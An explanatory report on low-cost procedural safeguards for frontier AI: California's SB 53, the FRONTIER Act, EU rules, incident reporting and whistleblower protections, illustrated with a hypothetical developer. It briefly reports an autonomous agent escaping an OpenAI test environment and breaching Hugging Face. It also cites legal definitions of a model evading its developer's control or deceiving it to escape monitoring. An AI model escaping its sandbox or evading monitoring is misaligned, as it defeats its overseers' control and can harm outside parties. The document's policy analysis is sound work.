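# Low-cost procedural safeguards for frontier AI: whistleblower protection, notice, incident reporting and audit access

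## What procedural safeguards are and why they are proposed for frontier AI

Procedural safeguards for frontier AI are legal duties that get information about dangerous AI models out of the companies that build them. A developer must publish its safety plans, report incidents to an authority, not punish employees who report danger, and give outside examiners access. The developer still decides what to build and when to release it. California enacted the first binding set of these safeguards in the United States in September 2025. The European Union has a comparable set for general-purpose models, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Congress has debated federal versions but not passed one.

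### The information gap

A company that trains a large AI model usually spends weeks or months testing it before release. Its staff ask the model for help with pathogens, set it to work on software with known security holes, and check whether it follows its instructions. They know which tests went badly and which ones they had no time to run. The public and the government know what the company chooses to tell them and what they can learn by using the finished product.

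Some of the most serious incidents happen before a product is released. In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an OpenAI test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that same week, Rep. Erin Houchin called an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Hugging Face was outside OpenAI and could report the breach, but if an escape affected only the developer's own machines, no outsider would have a reason to ask about it.

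Proposals to close the gap by law came before the laws themselves. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, named three features that make the most capable models hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, a released model is hard to keep from misuse, and models spread quickly beyond the reach of safeguards. It proposed safety standards, a way to enforce them, and visibility for regulators through disclosure, monitoring and whistleblower protection. It argued that regulators without information cannot tell what to regulate or which tool to use. For enforcement, it considered a supervisory authority with power to punish, and licences for releasing models and perhaps for developing them.

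Visibility was one part of a larger scheme, and California took up that part. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes a strategy of using transparency to produce information for later oversight, without directly limiting development.

The white paper's first point also implies that a company may know no more than the public about a model's dangers, because a developer can miss a dangerous capability in its own model. A duty to disclose cannot reveal a capability that nobody in the company knows about.

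### Which models, firms and risks the laws cover

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The word "could" is important because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. The researchers conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a statute and suggested using the amount of training computation as a proxy.

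Lawmakers adopted the stand-in by setting compute thresholds. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train a model above which a law applies to it. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion. The EU's AI Act sets it at a tenth of that, 10^25, for its safety duties. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the two thresholds.

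According to Epoch AI, the first model to pass the higher threshold of 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, with an estimated training compute of 4.6 × 10^26. Brookings states that no model passes the threshold and that it lies several orders of magnitude above current training runs, but that is out of date and, on Epoch AI's figures, was already wrong when the governor signed the law. Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run as of September 2026, at about 5 × 10^26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may also have passed the threshold. Epoch AI estimates its compute at 1.5 × 10^26 but labels the figure speculative and gives a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

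Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch often infers a model's computation from its test scores, a method that misses the true value by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's projection of around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 extends a trend. Only the developer knows whether its model is above the threshold, so outsiders have to estimate even which developers the law covers.

Computation is also an imperfect sign of danger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A very capable model can therefore fall below a threshold that a less efficient one exceeds. Critics of California's law cited by Brookings also fear that companies will deliberately stay just below its threshold.

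California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained or begun to train at least one model above the threshold. xAI is the clearest example. The law adds stricter duties for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff. Under the main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, a large developer needs only $50 million in revenue over three years but must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A laboratory that spends billions and sells little would therefore be large under the federal bill but not under California's law.

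Catastrophic risk is the level of harm that these laws address. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways:

- the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
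- it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a person, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that gives a group instructions for releasing a pathogen, with steps found in no public source, meets the definition. A model that only repeats what is in a textbook does not, and neither does a fall in a company's share price, however large. California's law, SB 53, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, has a somewhat different list of risks. Kodama and Chen note that it includes harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out.

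### One release under two kinds of rule

Suppose a company called Tarn is about to release a model called Tarn 4. In testing, the model supplied a missing step towards a dangerous pathogen in 4 of 100 attempts. Tarn added a filter, and in a second test the rate fell to 1 in 100. The head of testing thinks the second test was too easy and wants another month, but the chief executive wants to release the model on Monday.

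Under procedural rules, Tarn may release the model on Monday if it wishes, and no official decides whether 1 in 100 is low enough. Tarn must have a published plan for handling such risks and must follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment with the model. It may not punish the head of testing for taking the objection to the state's attorney general. If somebody later gets past the filter and people die, Tarn must report it.

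A substantive rule settles that question or gives somebody the power to settle it. The law might forbid the release of any model that gives such help at all, in which case Tarn could not release Tarn 4 until a better filter worked, and might lose the product altogether. Or Tarn might need a licence, which the authority might withhold for a month if it agreed with the head of testing.

Proposals of this second kind are before Congress. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the most powerful developers to submit their models for government testing before sale, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a system slowed or shut down. The FRONTIER Act combines the two kinds. Most of its sections deal with disclosure and audit,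 but section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

The boundary blurs somewhat in California, where the law binds large developers to their published plans. If Tarn's plan had promised no release above a rate of zero, Monday's release would break the law. But Tarn would have chosen that limit itself, and a company that expects enforcement has a reason to promise less.

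### Four sources of information

Procedural safeguards fall into four families. In Tarn's case each of them brings out something different.

Notice is the information a company must routinely publish or send to an authority. It covers every model subject to the law and comes before any harm occurs. Outsiders learn from it that Tarn tested whether its model could help with pathogens, found that it gave some help, and added a filter. But Tarn wrote the document and had no reason to mention that its head of testing disagreed.

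Reporting rights let insiders disclose that disagreement. These rights are the main route for information that management would rather withhold, including the fact that a published statement is false. They work only if someone has seen the problem and is willing to risk a career to report it, so the law focuses on what an employer may not do to that person.

Incident reporting reveals problems that nobody could have listed in advance. For example, three months after release, a user might find a wording that gets past the filter, which neither the safety plan nor the head of testing anticipated. How much a reporting duty reveals depends on what counts as an incident. Lieu's bill excludes events during structured testing, so Broadband Breakfast asks whether it would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

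An outside examiner can discover things the company does not know. Here, the examiner tries approaches that Tarn's staff had not thought of and finds that the true rate is 9 in 100. Only this family of safeguards addresses what a developer has missed in its own model. But the examiner sees only what the company or the law allows, and may be gone by the time the model changes.

The families also depend on one another. Kodama and Chen point out that employees in California may report a violation of the developer's published safety policy. The duty to publish gives employees a standard to report against, because a departure from a private plan would be much harder to call a violation. The FRONTIER Act as introduced included notice, incident reporting and outside audits, but none of the nine sections that Trahan's office summarised protects employees. A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection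 Act, covers employee protection.

### Why supporters call them cheap

Procedural safeguards are proposed for frontier AI partly because few firms are involved. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers "approximately five to eight companies", including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin said the FRONTIER Act would reach only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, and no startups.

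The other reason is that most of the information already exists. Tarn has run its tests and written up the results. Requiring it to publish a summary adds hours of work for engineers and lawyers, while requiring it to reach a lower failure rate could add months of research. According to Brookings, much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claimed to do, and Anthropic endorsed the bill partly for that reason.

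This reasoning is strongest for publishing a plan that already exists and weakest for outside examination, where the point is to learn something new and somebody has to pay for the examiner's time and the company's help. The number of covered firms may also grow, since cheaper computation lets more companies reach a fixed threshold. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by letting an official raise the thresholds but not lower them. Some venture capital investors also worry that customers and buyers will come to expect the same paperwork from companies that the law does not cover.

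### The main instruments

The table is current as of 4 December 2026. The Illinois bill had passed by June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum published *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A month later, Trahan's office listed the bill with the state statutes that the FRONTIER Act was aimed at.

| Instrument | Status | Covered firms |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force; signed 29 September 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
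| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, on terms similar to California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by June 2026 | Developers of frontier models |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model chapter | Applies since August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; safety duties from 10^25 FLOP |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460) | In a House committee since May 2025 | Employers of people who work on AI |
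| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026; in House committees | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; more duties at two levels of revenue and AI spending |

Neither federal bill is close to a vote. The whistleblower bill has not had a markup, the committee session where members amend a bill. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and her Republican co-author, Rep. Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

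The main change is to pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The July text would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting, all procedural duties in the sense used here. The outline Trahan released on 19 November would leave stricter state laws in force, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By the end of November she had not released the full text.

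## How the law protects employees who report danger

A whistleblower law limits what an employer may do to a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger through an approved route. Most American employers may dismiss a worker without giving a reason, so without such a law a company could fire someone for making a report. Congress has passed these laws one industry at a time. Separate laws cover railway workers and food packers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, but no federal statute covers private-sector workers in general, and none covers AI. People at AI companies rely mainly on state law, especially California's, because most frontier developers have their headquarters there.

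### The parts of a whistleblower law

Suppose that Tarn's head of testing believes the pathogen test on Tarn 4 was too easy and reports this to the state attorney general. Tarn dismisses her six weeks later. Whether she has a case depends on six parts of the law.

Whistleblowers are protected only if the law covers both them and what they report. Most statutes cover employees, but some cover only employees, which leaves out contractors, people who have already resigned and the staff of outside testing firms. General whistleblower statutes usually protect reports of illegal acts, and only some also protect reports of dangers that break no law.

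Most statutes protect an employee who reasonably believes what she reports, even if she turns out to be wrong. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) defines a reasonable belief as one that a person with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances. The guide was published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. If a head of testing reports that a test was too easy and a second team later shows that it was hard enough, she keeps her protection, provided that another competent tester could have shared her view.

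To be protected, she must also have reported the danger to someone the law lists. The list usually includes government agencies and her own superiors, but in the United States it does not include newspapers.

The head of testing then has to connect her dismissal to her report, and employers seldom put that connection in writing. Under California law and the main federal bill, she first has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, though it need not have been the only one. If she does, Tarn has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway, for example because it had already decided to close her team.

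The last part of the legal protection is the remedy. A dismissed employee may wait years for compensation for lost wages. A court order called an injunction can come early in a case and may keep her in her job while the case goes on.

### Dangers that break no law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the most important statute for AI employees today. It forbids employers to stop or punish reports to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a local, state or federal statute, rule or regulation, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*. A workplace notice from CSUDH, a California state university, quotes the code's definition of an employee as anyone who works for a private or public employer, so janitors have the same protection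 as researchers.

But section 1102.5 covers only reports about a violation of some law or regulation, and many AI dangers involve no violation. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company that releases a model after internal tests show that the model, with a little manipulation of its safeguards, gives extremely effective help to somebody making a biological weapon. Unless the release violated a law or regulation, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports it to the government.

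In an open letter in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts this complaint and applies it to the Hugging Face breach. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment and warned the government.

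Some existing laws protect employees who report dangers that break no law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers only government employees, protects workers who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, point to similar wording in Illinois and to a federal railway law that protects good-faith reports of hazardous conditions. Ganz and Koch recommend New York's statute as a model because it also covers lawful dangers. The Illinois law applies to every employee in the state, so AI researchers there may already have a protection that section 1102.5 does not give researchers in California.

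Trade secret law has the same gap. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. A tester who sends confidential test results to an official about a dangerous but lawful release therefore doesn't have that immunity.

### Whom SB 53 covers

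SB 53's whistleblower provisions fill part of the gap by forbidding frontier developers to punish certain employees who report either a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. They protect reports of danger even if no one has broken a law.

California's SB 53 protects only "covered employees". It defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a public database of AI laws). Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes injury or damage, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Tarn's head of testing and the security engineer who guards the weights both qualify. A designer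 of the chat interface almost certainly does not, even if she reads the same test results. The definition does not specify how much responsibility is enough, so it is unclear whether a programmer who spends one day a week on the pathogen filter qualifies.

The Institute for Law & AI described an earlier draft of the bill that covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, a scope the Institute called close to ideal. The enacted law protects fewer people, but it lowers the threshold for a qualifying risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

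The law still does not protect employees who report some serious dangers. The Institute imagines a model that gives extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives for a terrorist attack, and a company that makes false statements about its test results. The enacted text has this gap too, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover help with conventional explosives.

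The protection is strong within its limits. It covers risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold. A covered employee can get an injunction by showing reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must consider how refusing an injunction would discourage other employees from speaking, and an injunction stays in force during an appeal. However, the list of approved recipients includes the attorney general and federal authorities but oddly omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports.

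SB 53 affects everyone else at the company less directly. It expressly preserves section 1102.5, which lets any employee report a breach of law, and it gives developers new legal duties whose breach employees can report under that section. The chat designer cannot use SB 53's own whistleblower rules, but if Tarn publishes a false statement about its handling of catastrophic risk, she can report that under section 1102.5.

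### The federal bill, Connecticut and the EU

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025), whose House companion is H.R. 3460, would cover far more people. It would apply to current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, and has no compute threshold. It would protect them for reporting a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might allow the theft of state-of-the-art AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker would complain first to the Secretary of Labor and could go to a federal court, with a jury, if the Secretary had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs.

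Connecticut followed California with a law that Governor Ned Lamont signed on 27 May 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation*, 2026). Its whistleblower section took effect on 1 October. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines a covered employee almost as California does, but its protection is weaker in two ways. First, its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a model that evades its developer's control, unless the model also commits what would be a serious crime or helps with a weapon. Second, it forbids a developer to have a rule, policy or contract that allows retaliation. Read literally, that does not forbid a manager to retaliate on his own initiative, although a court might read it more broadly.

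The European Union has the broadest rules on who may report. Its Whistleblower Directive, applied through national law, protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, the directive covers essentially anyone who deals with a company professionally, including suppliers, shareholders, unpaid advisers and firms that evaluate models. The company has to prove that it did not retaliate. Whoever receives a report must acknowledge it within 7 days and give feedback within 3 months. If the official routes fail, the reporter may go public. But the directive protects reports of legal breaches, so how far it protects someone who reports a dangerous model depends on how much of the danger the AI Act makes unlawful.

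| | California Labor Code 1102.5 | SB 53, whistleblower part | Federal bill (not passed) | EU Directive, for AI Act breaches | Connecticut, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Anyone with a work-related link to the company | For danger, much the same group as SB 53 |
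| What they may report | A breach of any law or regulation | Danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law; a poor response to a specific danger; a security lapse | A breach of the AI Act | Danger from a catastrophic risk |
| How sure they must be | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to believe | Reasonable cause to believe |
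| Whom they may tell | Any government agency; superiors; colleagues who can investigate | State attorney general; federal authorities; superiors; covered colleagues who can investigate | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; superiors; colleagues who can act | The company; authorities; the public if those routes fail | No list of outside recipients |
| Who must prove what | Employee shows a contributing factor, then employer must rebut; a presumption helps for 90 days | Employee shows a contributing factor, then employer must rebut | Employee shows a contributing factor, then employer must rebut | Employer must show that it did not retaliate | No rule |
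| Remedy | Damages, legal fees and a civil penalty | Injunction and legal fees, on top of other laws' remedies | Job back, double lost pay, damages | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Lawsuit by the attorney general, with injunction and civil penalty |

Under another California law, SB 497, if an employer dismisses or demotes somebody within 90 days of a protected report, the court presumes retaliation until the employer shows otherwise.

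### One skipped test under five laws

A year later, Tarn is behind schedule and releases Tarn 5 without the pathogen test that its published plan promises before every release. A release engineer notices, as does an evaluator at an outside testing firm under contract to Tarn.

Skipping the test broke Tarn's plan, but section 1102.5 protects neither of them unless it also broke a law. In California, that depends on Tarn's revenue, because SB 53 binds only large developers to their plans. If Tarn took in $600 million last year, skipping the test was illegal, and section 1102.5 protects the engineer for telling a government agency, her manager or a colleague who can investigate. If Tarn took in $400 million, it had no duty under SB 53 to follow the plan, and she has no protection unless Tarn publicly claimed to have run the test. SB 53 forbids frontier developers of any size to materially mislead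 the public about how they manage catastrophic risk.

SB 53's own whistleblower rules cover the head of testing if she speaks up, but not the engineer, because assessing risk is not the engineer's job. If the company has the higher revenue, the head of testing can report the breach to the attorney general. Otherwise she has to report a danger, which is difficult because the test was skipped and nobody knows whether Tarn 5 is dangerous. She could argue from Tarn 4's results before the filter that a more capable successor probably does worse, but it is unclear whether a court would find that specific enough.

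The federal bill would treat the engineer and the head of testing alike and would let either report to Congress. A breach of SB 53 would not qualify, however, because the bill counts only violations of federal law. Connecticut's new rules protect the head of testing if she can show reasonable cause to believe there is a danger. The engineer has only the state's general whistleblower statute, which concerns violations of law.

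EU law gives the engineer her best chance of protection. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, so skipping the test may well breach the act, regardless of what Tarn's plan promised. She could report it to Tarn or to the authorities, including the EU's AI Office, which has its own channel for whistleblowers. EU law helps her if she works in Dublin, but probably not if she works in San Francisco.

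The evaluator has less protection under every American law, because her employer is the testing firm. SB 53 and the Connecticut act only bar a developer from punishing its own staff. Section 1102.5 and the federal bill would bar the testing firm from punishing her for reporting an offence at Tarn to a government agency, since neither requires the offence to be her employer's. They would not stop Tarn from cancelling the firm's contract or refusing it access to Tarn 6. If she complained to Tarn's managers first, they would not protect that complaint, because the managers are not her superiors. The federal bill would protect her against Tarn if she were self-employed and Tarn paid her directly. The EU directive covers her whether she works for the testing firm or is self-employed.

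In California, the engineer's protection therefore depends on what Tarn promised and how much it earns. Bullock and Arnold had warned the state's policy advisers that if the law protected only reports of broken company policy, companies would adopt weaker policies. SB 53 avoids this problem for covered employees, who may report a danger without pointing to any breach. Other employees at a large developer have fewer breaches to report if its safety plan is vaguer.

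### Proposed amendments

The Institute for Law & AI wants future laws to protect good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers, cover independent testers, and prevent employers from removing these rights by contract. It also wants a government office or hotline for AI reports. Bullock and Arnold think how reports are handled may matter even more than protection from retaliation. Without such an office, they expect no clear chain of command for assessing a warning or passing it to someone who can act. The federal bill already covers specific dangers and bars contracts that waive these rights, but it doesn't set up an office to receive reports.

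AIWI supports the bill and has published a longer list of changes with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a research group. The most important change would delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", so that the danger alone is enough for protection. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that no other federal whistleblower law has such a requirement, and that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, as proof that the worker had no right to protection. Tarn could use this defence against its head of testing by calling the filter on Tarn 4 an appropriate response, even though her complaint is that the test of the filter proved little.

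The objection is sound but somewhat overstated. Gitau and colleagues write that the worker would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, but the bill protects reports of conduct that she "reasonably believes" to be a violation. She would therefore need a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, not proof. The company's lawyers could still argue over the phrase in every case.

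Gitau and colleagues would also let workers report breaches of state AI laws, which would close the gap that left the engineer unprotected. They would extend the bill to evaluators by covering anyone, paid or not, whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Their precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under that act, many of them because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the publicly traded company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it also covers contractors' employees.

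Other proposals address the ways an AI company can hurt an employee. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported data, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether "back pay" includes shares that an employee had yet to receive, so Gitau and colleagues would explicitly include equity in the remedy. Many employees also hold visas that depend on their employer, and losing their job can force them to leave the country. The proposal would let them stay for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending. AIWI would also add injunctions and the 90-day presumption, both of which California already has.

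Ganz and Koch raise the problem of "duty speech", meaning a report that is part of the employee's normal work. Employers pay testers to find dangers, so a company might argue that a tester who wrote up a bad result was only doing her job and made no protected report. The problem is sharpest under SB 53, which covers only people whose job includes handling risk and does not rule out this argument in its text.

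The boldest proposal would protect some public disclosures. A worker could go to the press if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. The protection would not cover classified information. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that American law has no precedent for such protection.

### The case for narrow coverage

The Institute for Law & AI favours broader protection but sets out the main objections to it. A law that protected every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights or research secrets by hiring one employee who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Public disclosure could also be dangerous. For example, a tester who published the details of how a model helps with a pathogen would give them to the people most likely to misuse them.

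These are good reasons to restrict whom a worker may tell, but much weaker reasons to restrict which workers may speak, because an engineer who speaks in confidence to the attorney general leaks no more than the head of testing would. The Institute draws a similar conclusion and suggests that a broad law could require workers to report to a designated office that handles secrets safely. SB 53 already exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The security argument does count against AIWI's proposal on public disclosure, which excludes classified information but not dangerous unclassified technical details.

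A worker who reports confidentially still faces some legal risk. The federal bill protects a "lawful act" of reporting, and the immunity in trade secret law covers only reports of suspected violations of law. A company could therefore argue that sending the government secret test results about a danger that breaks no law was not a "lawful act". Ganz and Koch recommend that whistleblower laws include an express immunity for protected disclosures, which would resolve this question.

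Another objection to covering contractors and third parties is cost. The expert group that advised California on frontier AI wrote that covering them might require developers to build additional reporting channels. AIWI replies that the EU already requires companies with more than 50 employees to run channels open to this wider group, that most of the AI companies concerned comply there, and that the change has not brought an overwhelming number of reports. AIWI also cites a 2021 study of companies' satisfaction with the channels, which deserves some caution because EQS, the firm that produced it, sells whistleblowing software. The point about existing channels is stronger, since a company that has built one for Europe can open it to Americans at little extra cost.

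A broad law will also protect some employees who are wrong. An employee who misreads a test result can start an investigation that wastes weeks of the company's time. The reasonable-belief standard excludes reports that no competent colleague would have made, but it deliberately protects honest mistakes. That seems reasonable when the possible danger is a pathogen and a mistaken report would only take up some lawyers' time. Protecting mistaken reports is harder to justify when the risk is small, which is one argument for keeping words like "substantial" and "specific" in the law.

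### The federal bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the Senate bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. He chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which Senator Bill Cassidy chairs. Twenty-two groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill, according to Grassley's office (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

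In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contained whistleblower protections.

In late September Grassley tried and failed to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the attempt but names no objector and gives no reason for the failure. The bill was still pending on 5 November, and no version of it had become law by 4 December.

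## Secrecy agreements, internal channels and evidence on whistleblowing

A law against retaliation helps only an employee who decides to speak, and people at AI companies have several reasons not to. They have signed contracts that restrict what they may say, and much of their pay comes as shares. Only a few companies do this work, so a researcher who falls out with one has few others to apply to. Many also expect nobody to act on a report, which Ganz and Koch call the primary deterrent to whistleblowing.

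### What employees sign

A confidentiality agreement restricts disclosing information, whereas a non-disparagement agreement restricts criticism, even when every fact behind it is already public. If Tarn's head of testing resigns and tells a newspaper that the model helped with a pathogen in 4 of 100 attempts, she breaches the confidentiality agreement. Saying only that Tarn is careless would reveal nothing, but it may still breach a non-disparagement agreement.

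Under California's SB 53, frontier developers cannot use contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports to the attorney general or a federal authority. The law does not ban non-disparagement agreements as such, so a company can still use contracts to keep former staff from talking to journalists, outside researchers and the public.

Shares make these contracts more powerful. AI companies usually grant shares that vest, meaning employees earn them by staying for a set time. Employees who leave early lose their unvested shares, so they have a reason to stay and keep quiet until the shares vest. A threat to cancel vested shares goes further because it puts pay they have already earned at risk.

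### The OpenAI agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement with the company. A Vox reporter saw the agreement, which forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to passages quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

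Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by refusing to promise lifelong silence, according to Sayidali and colleagues. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called a threat to take back vested shares "egregious and unusual".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said that the provision should never have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published incorporation papers from April 2023 for the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity. The papers contained similar language and carried Altman's signature, though the signature does not prove that he read them.

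On 23 May, six days after Vox's first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed the agreement. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that the company was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released a majority of past employees from these clauses. Quartz noted that the release excluded those whose clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them.

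Press coverage brought about this retreat, and no court or regulator ordered it. In a letter later that year, two members of Congress were still asking Altman about the clauses (Warren and Trahan, 2024). Nobody has shown that OpenAI ever took a former employee's shares. But the threat could silence employees without being carried out, and those who stayed silent would leave no cases to count.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

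Kokotajlo was one of the thirteen people behind the open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked or were working at OpenAI, and two had ties to Google DeepMind. Five were still employed at one of the two companies, and four of those five signed anonymously. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by blocking vested benefits.
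- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns with the public too, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go to the public.

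William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and signed the letter, writes in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that one purpose of the principles was to get concerns to people who could handle them without having to trust the company. He also distinguishes intellectual property, which a rival could use to copy a system, from confidential information, which is anything the company has not published. Internal discussions and many details of safety systems are confidential but not useful to a competitor.

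The letter set much of the agenda for the laws that followed. SB 53 lets covered employees report dangers even when no law has been broken, and it requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting process. But those reports go only to the company's own officers and directors, not to the independent expert organisation the letter called for. AIWI's proposal on public disclosure retains the letter's last principle.

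### How an internal channel works

Most employees who see a problem would rather have the company fix it than go to the government. An internal channel is the company's procedure for receiving reports of problems from employees. Suppose Tarn's head of testing uses one on the Thursday before Tarn 4's planned Monday release.

She first files a report through a web form or telephone line that does not record her name. A good system gives her a case number, so an investigator can send her questions without learning who she is. Anonymity may still give her little protection, because if only three people have seen the pathogen results, her managers can guess who wrote the report.

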